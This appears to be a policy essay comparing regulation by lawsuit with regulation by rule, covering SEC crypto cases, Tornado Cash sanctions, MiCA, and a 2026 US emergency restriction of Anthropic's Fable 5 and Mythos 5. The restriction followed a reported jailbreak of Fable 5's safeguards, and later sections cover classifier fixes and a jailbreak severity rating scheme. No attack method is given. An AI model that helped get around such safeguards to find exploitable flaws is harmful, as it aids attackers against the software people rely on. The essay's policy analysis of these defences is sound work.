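Companies have very little power to get rules in advance, since an agency can satisfy the court with a few pages of reasons for refusing. A company can argue unfair surprise only after the agency sues, when it is already paying lawyers and its customers are worried. Bibas agreed with the decision but thought the SEC's strategy raised a constitutional problem, because people must have fair notice of what the law forbids. Coinbase had screened tokens with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and the SEC cited the questionnaire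 as evidence that Coinbase knew the law. Companies have less reason to document careful compliance if agencies use the documents against them.

The SEC could reasonably point out that it had said since 2017 that some tokens were securities, and that Coinbase itself told investors in 2021 that remarks by individual officials were not SEC policy. Coinbase had notice that the law might apply, but much less notice of which tokens it covered.

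### The reversal

A week after the Third Circuit's ruling, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and appointed new leaders at the SEC. On 21 January 2025 the agency announced a task force to develop rules for digital assets. It dropped the Coinbase case on 27 February, then the cases against Kraken, Cumberland and Consensys in March, Dragonchain in April, and Binance and the promoter Ian Balina in May.

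New leaders often change which cases an agency brings, but they normally continue the ones already in court. *Recent Dismissals Offer Insights into SEC’s Current Enforcement Strategy* (Stewart, Klein and Liu, 2025) describes the mass dismissal of active cases on policy grounds as "without recent precedent". The SEC also dropped several cases unrelated to digital assets. Most alleged technical violations, not fraud, and relied on fairly new legal theories.

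The SEC changed its explanation as well. When it dismissed the Coinbase case, it said the decision rested on its plans for new rules, "not on any assessment of the merits", according to SKrypto's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*. The SEC was much harsher in its April 2026 statement, which appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), saying that seven cryptocurrency registration cases had "produced no investor benefit or protection" and reflected a misinterpretation of the law. Its chair, Paul Atkins, announced an end to regulation by enforcement. Orrick (2026) reported that Democratic senators had questioned Atkins about the dismissals and the late release of the year's enforcement figures.

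The claim about benefits goes too far. Registration is supposed to prevent losses, so the absence of proven losses does not show that registration was useless. The seven dismissed cases on the SEC's own list include the Binance suit, in which the SEC had also accused the exchange of mishandling customers' money and misleading investors. But the Ripple judge had also looked for proof of harm to investors and found none, well before the SEC's leadership changed.

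SKrypto, a law firm's blog that had criticised many of the SEC's earlier cases, suggested that the SEC could have taken the less drastic step of settling with Coinbase, without imposing a penalty or specifying which tokens were securities. SKrypto thought the SEC was about to win. That overstates Judge Failla's ruling, because at that stage she had to assume the SEC's factual claims were true. But a settlement would have let the SEC change its policy without implying that its staff had been wrong to bring the case.

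### Which decisions lasted

The new leaders tried to undo several kinds of decision at about the same time, so the results give a rough comparison of how durable each kind was.

| Earlier decision | What the new leaders did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounting policy on safeguarding customers' digital assets | Withdrew it | Gone within 72 hours of the inauguration |
| Lawsuit against Coinbase | Dismissed it permanently | Gone after 38 days |
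| Formal rule widening the definition of a securities dealer | Dropped an appeal to save it | Gone in February 2025, after a court had ruled against it |
| Court judgment against Ripple | Agreed to cut the penalty to $50 million | Still in force |

The penalty against Ripple survived because the SEC no longer controlled it. Ripple's chief lawyer announced the $50 million deal in March 2025, Law360 reported, but Torres refused to reduce the penalty or lift the ban, according to Securities Docket. The full judgment remains in effect, according to the SEC's *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen* (2025), which announced the end of the appeals. Ripple owes $125 million because its case reached judgment before the SEC's leadership changed, while Coinbase paid no penalty because its case was still undecided. This difference gives companies good reason to prolong future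 lawsuits until an election.

Davis Polk concluded that the SEC might have achieved something more lasting if it had written rules after public comment. The law offers some support for this. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for cancelling a rule. The road safety regulator had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering airbags. An agency can drop a lawsuit with much less justification. But the dealer rule was a formal rule, and it didn't last either. The SEC had adopted it three to two, along party lines, and industry groups soon persuaded a court to strike it down. A rule that only one party supports may be little more durable than a lawsuit.

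Companies cannot fully rely on the new leniency either. The Howey test is still the law, and private investors and state officials can sue regardless of the SEC's position. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Pullback Leaves Crypto Enforcement to State, Private Suits* (2025) expected more of these suits as the SEC pulled back. A later SEC could also start bringing registration cases again. The agency lost credibility because its threats and its assurances both depend on who is in charge.

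### What enforcement did well

Fraud cases are the best argument for using existing law. They need no special rules for tokens, because lying to investors is illegal whatever the product. The SEC brought such cases under both leaderships. In the 2025 fiscal year, it charged the founder of PGI Global over an alleged $198 million scheme, accusing the founder of taking more than $57 million of it. A broad ban on deception covers new types of token immediately, whereas a legislature that tried to list every forbidden type would probably miss the next one. California's suit against OpenAI likewise applies general laws to conduct that the state's AI law did not cover.

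Large totals are a weaker measure of what victims get back. The SEC obtained orders for $17.9 billion across all its cases in that fiscal year. Excluding a long-running Ponzi scheme case and sums that other courts' orders had already covered, the total was about $2.7 billion. The SEC returned about $262 million to harmed investors that year.

The FTX case supports both sides. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, let a private trading firm use customers' deposits, and prosecutors convicted him under ordinary fraud law within a year of the collapse. But securities law separates the roles of exchange, broker and clearing house partly to make such abuses harder. The SEC objected that Coinbase combined all three roles without supervision, which was a reasonable concern after FTX, though the agency did not accuse Coinbase of theft.

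Enforcement came too late. Prosecutors punished the fraud after customers had lost their money, and the SEC sued the largest exchanges only after the crash. If the SEC had spent 2018 writing a short rule on how trading platforms must hold customers' assets, it could have dealt with the most obvious danger without deciding the status of every token. Congress shares the blame because it did not pass the new law Gensler had asked for.

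### Sanctions on software nobody could switch off

The US Treasury tried something more drastic with Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users put coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes it hard to link the withdrawal to the deposit. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by hackers working for North Korea.

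Sanctions normally pressure a person or company that can change its behaviour, but the core of Tornado Cash was a set of programs that its developers had made impossible to alter or remove. The programs kept running after the Treasury imposed sanctions, and North Korea's hackers had no reason to obey. The people most likely to comply were Americans who wanted privacy for lawful reasons, such as hiding a donation or their total savings. Five weeks later, the Treasury explained how they could apply for a licence to recover money they had already deposited. Like the late exemptions for Anthropic's models, this later guidance suggests that the original restrictions were too broad.

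Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase. A trial judge sided with the Treasury in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for the users on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block foreign "property", and the judges held that programs nobody can own, control or keep others from using are not property. They acknowledged the danger from money laundering but left it to Congress to update the law.

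The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, almost four months after the ruling and more than two and a half years after the designation. The government could have lifted the sanctions with a single notice at any time, but it had set no date or condition for doing so. It also tried to end the lawsuit without a final judgment, which would have left it free to impose the sanctions again, but in April the trial judge declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

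After the delisting, prosecutors continued their case against Roman Storm, one of the developers. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the two more serious charges, money laundering and evading sanctions. The government had more success against a developer than against the program itself, and the conviction did not stop the program from running.

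### The European rulebook

The European Union wrote its rules before most of the lawsuits. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) requires companies that issue certain tokens or provide services such as trading and storage to meet common standards. A licence from one member country is valid in all of them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | European Commission proposes the regulation |
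| June 2023 | Regulation becomes law |
| June 2024 | Rules for stablecoins begin to apply |
| December 2024 | Rules for exchanges and other service companies begin to apply |
| July 2026 | Final deadline for existing companies to get a licence |

Crypto companies knew more than a year before the European rules took effect what they would have to do, and could decide whether it was worthwhile. Coinbase got its licence in Luxembourg and Kraken in Ireland, both in June 2025. Stablecoins are tokens that promise to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar or one euro. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, did not apply for permission, and the big exchanges stopped offering its coin to European customers. Tether lost part of its market, but nobody had to sue it to find out whether the rules applied.

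Giving advance notice made the process slower, too slow for a regulator facing a sudden danger. More than four years passed between the proposal and the rules for exchanges, and the crash of 2022 and the failure of FTX both happened in that time.

MiCA also does not cover services that operate in a fully decentralised way, without any intermediary, although this was the feature that had first surprised regulators. It would therefore not have solved the problem of Tornado Cash. It largely leaves out lending too. In 2025 the EU's financial stability board found another weakness, in stablecoins that a European company and a foreign one issue jointly as a single coin. In a panic, holders around the world might all ask the European company for their money, and it would hold only part of the reserves. The board recommended banning the arrangement.

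A detailed rulebook doesn't remove discretion either. National regulators grant the licences, and a company can choose a country it expects to be lenient. In July 2025 the EU's markets authority reviewed how Malta had licensed one company and found that Malta's regulator should have examined the company more thoroughly.

### Replacing lawsuits with rules

The new SEC leadership promised rules to replace the lawsuits. Atkins told staff in June 2025 to consider an "innovation exemption" that would let companies offer new products while the agency worked on permanent rules, and the SEC later launched a wider programme called Project Crypto. Commissioner Hester Peirce proposed temporary relief for token issuers that publish certain information, keep it up to date and agree not to dispute the SEC's authority if it accuses them of fraud. This is a sensible bargain, because the issuer gets certainty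 and the SEC keeps its most useful power, which is to pursue fraud. The SEC can already grant such exemptions without Congress, but a later commission could withdraw them, so they would be less durable than a law.

Congress acted first on stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025, requires issuers to back every dollar of stablecoins with a dollar of cash or other safe assets such as short-term government debt. Issuers must publish the contents of their reserves every month and may not pay interest to holders. Under the law, stablecoins from approved issuers are not securities, which settles for one kind of token a question the SEC had argued in court for years. Congress gave regulators until 18 July 2026 to write the detailed rules, and the law must take effect by 18 January 2027.

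Other tokens are harder to classify, and two agencies claim authority over them. The CLARITY Act, which the House of Representatives passed in July 2025, would leave the SEC in charge when a company raises money by selling tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees markets in contracts for goods such as oil and wheat, would supervise trading in tokens whose networks no longer depend on a central team. This division resembles Bibas's idea that a token can stop being a security as it matures.

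The division would give companies a clearer answer than the Howey test, but it would make the CFTC, the smaller agency, responsible for a large new market. The CFTC asked for $410 million for its 2026 budget, 12% more than the year before. Timothy Massad, who led the agency under President Obama, worried that this would not be enough for the extra work.

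## Restricting a released AI model by emergency order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's AI models offline with a single letter. Export-control law let it act without first going to court, as the SEC had to do when it objected to a token sale, in cases that could last for years. Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a much gentler approach to the same kind of model.

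### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. A model above a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, would decide which models had crossed the threshold.

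Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

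The 30 days come before the first limited release, which goes only to trusted partners. The order does not set how long that stage lasts before the public release, so the total delay could be much longer than a month.

The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covered only one section of the order and did not stop a department from using a different law, though developers could easily have taken it as a promise about government policy in general. Even the voluntary scheme puts some pressure on companies to join. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, warned that companies that stay out might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

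In June, none of the plan's parts existed yet. The plan also covered only unreleased models, so it had no procedure for a danger discovered after a model's release.

### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend important software.

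Testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had said at the launch that it did not expect the safeguards to be perfect.

By Friday 12 June, officials knew of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got help finding software flaws. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic that afternoon. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

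| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June, as ordered | Americans only | Americans at those partners only |
| 12 June, in practice | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody outside the exemptions | Certain US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Certain US organisations, with talks about the rest |

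According to Willison, the heads of Anthropic's safeguards team and of the team that attacks the company's own models were due to meet Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, mostly stayed out of the talks, and people familiar with them thought this had reduced the friction.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense because Anthropic already knew who its users were. Its earlier return also suggests that officials need not have included Mythos 5 in the order. A way around Fable 5's safeguards reveals little about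 a model that was supposed to have fewer of them and went only to chosen defenders. Officials may have worried about foreign staff at those partners, but they could have asked the partners to deal with that.

The department lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The evidence behind the letter

In its statement on the first evening, Anthropic, which wanted its products back on the market, complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen a demonstration of a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak.

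After more than two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic said that its own older model Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. If so, the letter was a poor way to achieve its stated aim of keeping such help from foreign military intelligence, because users in China could have used a Chinese model for the work the Amazon researchers demonstrated.

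Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs Luta Security, broadly agreed with Anthropic. She read a copy of the report that Anthropic had shared with her and was not paid for her opinion. She judged that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work. Willison quotes her as explaining that the code in the tests contained only flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted. The researchers had therefore not shown Fable 5 finding a new flaw in real software. Moussouris also argued that nobody could remove the ability shown in the tests without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

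Anthropic compared what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5 with what other models could do, but it did not publish a test of what a more determined person could have obtained with the same method. Anthropic described the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so an official who learned that one filter had failed could reasonably want to know whether the method also worked on much harder targets. Anthropic was confident that it did not, but outsiders have only the company's word for this.

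The government has explained much less. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" in addressing the risks, and Wingrove and Metz found it unclear which steps had satisfied the department. Officials had told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. A company cannot plan around that condition unless officials also specify the concerns and what would resolve them.

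A person familiar with the administration's thinking gave Axios a less technical explanation, in an article that Willison quotes. The person said it might come down to "an attitude fix" by Anthropic, after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. Bad relations may well have made the letter harsher, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because officials soon asked Anthropic's main competitor to hold back a model too.

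### Why the restriction was so broad

The legal tool was part of the problem. Export controls regulate which foreigners may receive a technology, so officials had to define the excluded group by nationality. Under the letter, an American criminal could in principle have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in France could not. The actual effect was broader because Anthropic could not check users' nationality on a Friday evening.

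Officials had narrower options. They could have told Anthropic privately about the method, given the company a few days to block it, and restricted the model only if that failed. If that seemed too slow, they could have asked Anthropic to turn off Fable 5's help with security work. The product already had a way to do this, since it passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and its other uses could have continued.

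The best case for the letter is that officials had very little time and could not tell how far the safeguards had failed. This would justify stopping the model for a few days while somebody found out, but 18 days is much harder to justify. Government testers could have checked Anthropic's claim about other models quickly, because the report described only a small number of flaws. If they found the claim was wrong, they could have published at least that conclusion.

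The restriction also harmed security, because defenders use the same abilities as attackers. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Firms that had started using Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks, although Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to everybody, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A later test gives this some support. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported attacking the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not break those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

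The government had restricted the two products with the stronger safeguards. But FAR.AI published its test in late July, after Anthropic had improved Fable 5's filters. A model with weak safeguards may also be less dangerous if it is less capable. Officials should consider both safeguards and capability, but the public record does not show whether they did.

### What the 18 days left behind

The legal restriction was easy to reverse. Officials lifted it in two steps, and customers had Fable 5 back within a day of the second. The product returned to users worldwide, so officials had dropped the nationality limit instead of making Anthropic enforce it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained what changes, if any, addressed the original concern about foreign users.

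The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as an emergency.

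The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic has not published the rate, but even a low one can affect many people. As a hypothetical example, suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

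Users do not lose these requests entirely, because Opus 4.8 answers them instead. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could discover the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier would have made little difference in the case that led to it. It would matter only if the method could also have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 cannot do. Neither side has said publicly whether it could, so the classifier's benefit is unknown.

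Anthropic also made four promises to the government.

| Subject | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Early access | Let officials test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff |
| Information | Quickly report significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them |
| Resources | Create teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests |
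| Industry standard | Work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard |

Some of this was happening before June, and all of it might be useful. But the executive order allows up to 30 days of early access, while Anthropic's first promise sets no limit. The promises also have no end date, so the government lifted a temporary restriction and got a lasting arrangement with one company. The two sides negotiated the terms while the company's best products were offline, which gave it a strong reason to make concessions.

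Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wants officials to use that power only under a law, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These requirements would not necessarily have prevented the restriction of Fable 5, but officials would have had to put their evidence in writing.

### A request to OpenAI

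On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first give GPT-5.6 only to selected partners approved by the US government. It planned a wider release in the following weeks.

This was a better response than the letter to Anthropic in most ways. It came before release, so nobody lost a product they depended on. The model went first to users the government trusted, and OpenAI said from the start that the limit was temporary. It also closely resembled the voluntary scheme that officials were still designing, in which the government and the developer choose the first users together. The executive order thus influenced events more than a month before officials had finished the scheme.

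The weakness of a request is that officials do not have to justify it. They did not need to cite a law, produce a finding or set a date, and they made no formal decision that a company or customer could challenge. OpenAI could have refused, but the request was only partly voluntary because the same government had shut down a competitor's newest models two weeks earlier.

Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein had already titled their analysis of the executive order "AI Governance by Phone Call" (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The phrase fits the GPT-5.6 case even better. Phone calls are quick and flexible, but a third company could learn very little from the two cases about when it would face similar action.

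### The scheme that officials finished in August

The 60-day deadline fell on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The officials had more or less met their deadline, unlike those who had to replace the policy on dangerous virus research.

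The companies learned rules that were not made public. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details were still confidential. Three weeks later, the NSA's deputy director would not identify the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

As DiMolfetta's title indicates, the NSA also wanted access to more than the few models that might be dangerous. This has a practical reason, since testers cannot know whether a model has crossed a threshold until they test it. But if every new model goes to the NSA first, testing becomes a routine stage of release, and the promise not to create a preclearance requirement loses much of its meaning. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to follow a voluntary scheme.

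The NSA is in some ways well suited to judging AI models, because it has some of the government's best hackers and can compare a model's abilities to those of secret tools and to secret intelligence on what foreign attackers can do. But it also breaks into foreign systems, so it has an interest in the abilities it is judging. A company might reasonably ask whether the agency would use an unreleased model to find flaws for its own purposes. The executive order calls for limits on how officials use the models, but the public cannot check what those limits are.

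### How to rate a jailbreak

Meanwhile, the companies were working on a public standard. On 10 November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Like the scores that security experts give to software flaws, it grades each jailbreak, in this case by capability gain, scope and ease of use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The proposal follows work that Anthropic and its partners began after the June dispute. Anthropic's July draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

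| Criterion | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools can do the same |
| Breadth | Works for many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Leads to a working attack with little skill or effort | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
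| Discoverability | Already public | Confidential, or takes months of specialist work to find |

The total gives a provisional band, from informational to critical. Reviewers may then raise the band but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if fixing it will take a long time, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

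Capability gain is the most important of the four criteria because a score of zero ends the process and the jailbreak counts as informational, regardless of the other three. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the June finding would score zero, since weaker public models could do everything described in the report.

Suppose officials disagreed and gave it a 1 because they thought the method might help with slightly harder targets. The finding might also get 1 for breadth, because it was fairly narrow, and 1 for ease of weaponisation, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand. It gets 0 for discoverability because the method was confidential on 12 June. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, the total is 3 out of 16.

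Within four days, the press had described the method. Discoverability could now be 4, which would raise the total to 7. The letter and the argument about it drew attention to the method, so the government's response could have more than doubled the method's score. A regulator who restricts a famous product should expect this and try to get the developer to fix the problem before announcing anything.

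The example also shows that the scale wouldn't have settled the disagreement that mattered in June. Anthropic and the government would have filled in most of the table the same way but argued about capability gain. That argument would have been much more useful than the one they had, because each side would have had to name the tools it was comparing Fable 5 with, and testers could have run the comparison.

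The baseline for that comparison moves over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got an AI model to find the flaw just before then would have given attackers something new, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This is the right way to measure how much one jailbreak adds to the danger. However, if all the leading models get better at hacking at the same time, each company's jailbreaks will look minor compared with the others, even as the total danger grows. OpenAI's exception for careless rivals has a similar problem.

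Who does the scoring also matters. In Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, safety researchers complain that AI companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it and do not guarantee that they will act. A company has an obvious reason to give jailbreaks of its own product low scores, while the person who found the jailbreak may prefer a high score because it makes the discovery look more important. A government tester could score each serious finding separately from the company, and the two could publish their scores whenever they differ by more than one band.

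### Whether a secret playbook can be credible

Officials have good reasons to keep the NSA's test itself secret. If they published the questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the agency most. Schools likewise keep exam questions secret until the exam, but they tell students the syllabus, the pass mark, the date and how to appeal.

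The executive order made some of the equivalent facts public, including who decides and the 30-day limit. A developer can also ask whether its model counts as covered, and officials can share their assessment. The scheme may therefore be fairly predictable for a company that takes part, but it is much less so for everybody else. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether they will meet the classified criteria, and that the public will have no chance to comment on them. Foreign developers may be unwilling to hand an unreleased model to an American spy agency, or their own governments may not allow it. Customers cannot tell whether a new model will arrive next week or next month.

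A secret threshold also has little effect on how carefully companies behave. A developer that does not know the threshold may stay well below it or gamble on not having crossed it, and officials cannot steer the developer towards caution.

An unpublished plan hurts credibility even more, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following it. Officials who depart from a public plan have to explain themselves, and that penalty makes an escape clause work. If they depart from a secret plan, only the companies involved will notice, and those companies may not want to complain about an agency they will need again. The companies could not go to court either, because the executive order creates no enforceable rights. If officials extended a developer's 30 days to 60, its only recourse would be to release the model anyway and risk receiving a letter.

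Officials could fix much of this without revealing the test. They could publish how many models they had examined, how many counted as covered, how long they had kept access and how often they had asked for a delay. Members of Congress with security clearance could check the figures against the secret records. This would show whether officials were keeping to their own limits, though it would not make the threshold predictable.

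The more important step is to publish a plan for jailbreaks found after release, because the government had none in June. The plan need not contain secrets. For example, the developer could handle informational and low findings in the normal way and report them. A medium finding would start a 14-day deadline for a fix. A high one would mean turning off the affected function for unvetted users, and only a critical one would allow officials to suspend the whole model, for a few days at a time. Under these rules, officials who rated the June finding two bands higher than Anthropic did would have given the company two weeks to write its new classifier, and Fable 5 would have stayed online in the meantime.

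## Responding to a discovery that cannot be published

Anthropic could respond to the June jailbreak with a new filter. A weakness in widely used encryption is harder to fix, because banks, phone makers and armies rely on the same few algorithms and each has to replace them in its own systems. When AI companies found such weaknesses in 2026, US officials already had a plan for replacing the algorithms, but none for dealing with the research that had exposed the weaknesses. They reportedly asked the companies to stop that research.

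On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

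### A plan made for a different danger

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets anyone check a digital signature. It depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. The two most common systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for replacement algorithms in 2024. These post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers and use different mathematics.

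According to the companies, the new standards don't share the weaknesses that AI found. Officials had prepared for a new kind of computer rather than for AI that was better at mathematics, but the remedy, switching to the new standards, was the same. They could therefore recommend the switch without explaining the discovery.

They also had a timetable. An executive order in June 2026 set deadlines for the government's most important systems, and NIST published its final transition report on 27 October. The report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), meaning that organisations may still use them but should be moving away. NIST will disallow both after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

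| What has to switch | Earlier deadline | Position on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The most sensitive US government networks | First deadline on 1 January 2027 | NSA says to "immediately accelerate", with no new date |
| Key agreement in important federal systems | 2030 | No new date |
| Digital signatures in important federal systems | 2031 | No new date |
| Everything else under NIST's standards | 2035 | NIST has promised a faster timetable |
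| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

Only the companies had set a new date. "Several years out" is too vague to measure the change exactly, but the middle of 2027 is three and a half years before the end of 2030.

Switching to new encryption early helps even if no attack becomes practical for years, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's messages have to stay secret for ten years, and that somebody will be able to break the old encryption in eight. Every message the hospital sends before it switches is at risk, and switching can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. If the hospital switches in six months instead of four years, it puts three and a half fewer years of messages at risk.

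Replacing signatures late does less harm than replacing key agreement late, because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old kind. This is a good reason to replace key agreement first. The exception is hardware that checks signatures on its own firmware. NSA (2026) warned that such devices may be difficult to update, so their owners may have to buy new ones.

The plan was less suited to an urgent switch. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) noted a strange tension between the NSA's urgent announcement and its six-step list, which begins with an inventory of the encryption an organisation uses. An organisation still making that inventory is a long way from finishing. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) feared a rushed version of the Y2K work, in which engineers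 had years to plan and test their date fixes. A rushed switch costs more and can take down important systems.

### Telling the defenders first

The companies mostly followed a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the people who can fix it, gives them time, and then publishes. Many researchers allow about 90 days. The delay protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry.

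The custom of privately warning whoever can fix a flaw before publishing it suits a software bug that one company can patch. Nobody owns an encryption algorithm, and millions of people have to replace it, so a researcher cannot warn them all privately. Even naming the algorithm would help attackers decide where to look.

Anthropic had disclosed less dangerous findings more openly. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). In November it showed the government and a group of outside cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, before publishing them. It reported the weaknesses in deployed encryption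 to the government and published only a warning.

The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but they have announced no date for publishing the rest. Ninety days would be far too short for this switch, but without any date the disclosure lacks the pressure that normally makes the custom work. Organisations that ignore the warning will face no deadline until NIST or Congress sets one.

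Published attacks are also easier to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run the HAWK attack for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, which experts had to examine more carefully. Outsiders cannot test or examine the secret findings.

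### What people guessed

The NSA's advice had to be specific enough to follow, so readers searched it for clues. The NSA told operators to look for several unapproved methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. These include P-256, a smaller curve that much of the internet uses. But as Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?*, the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one off the list does not mean it is insecure.

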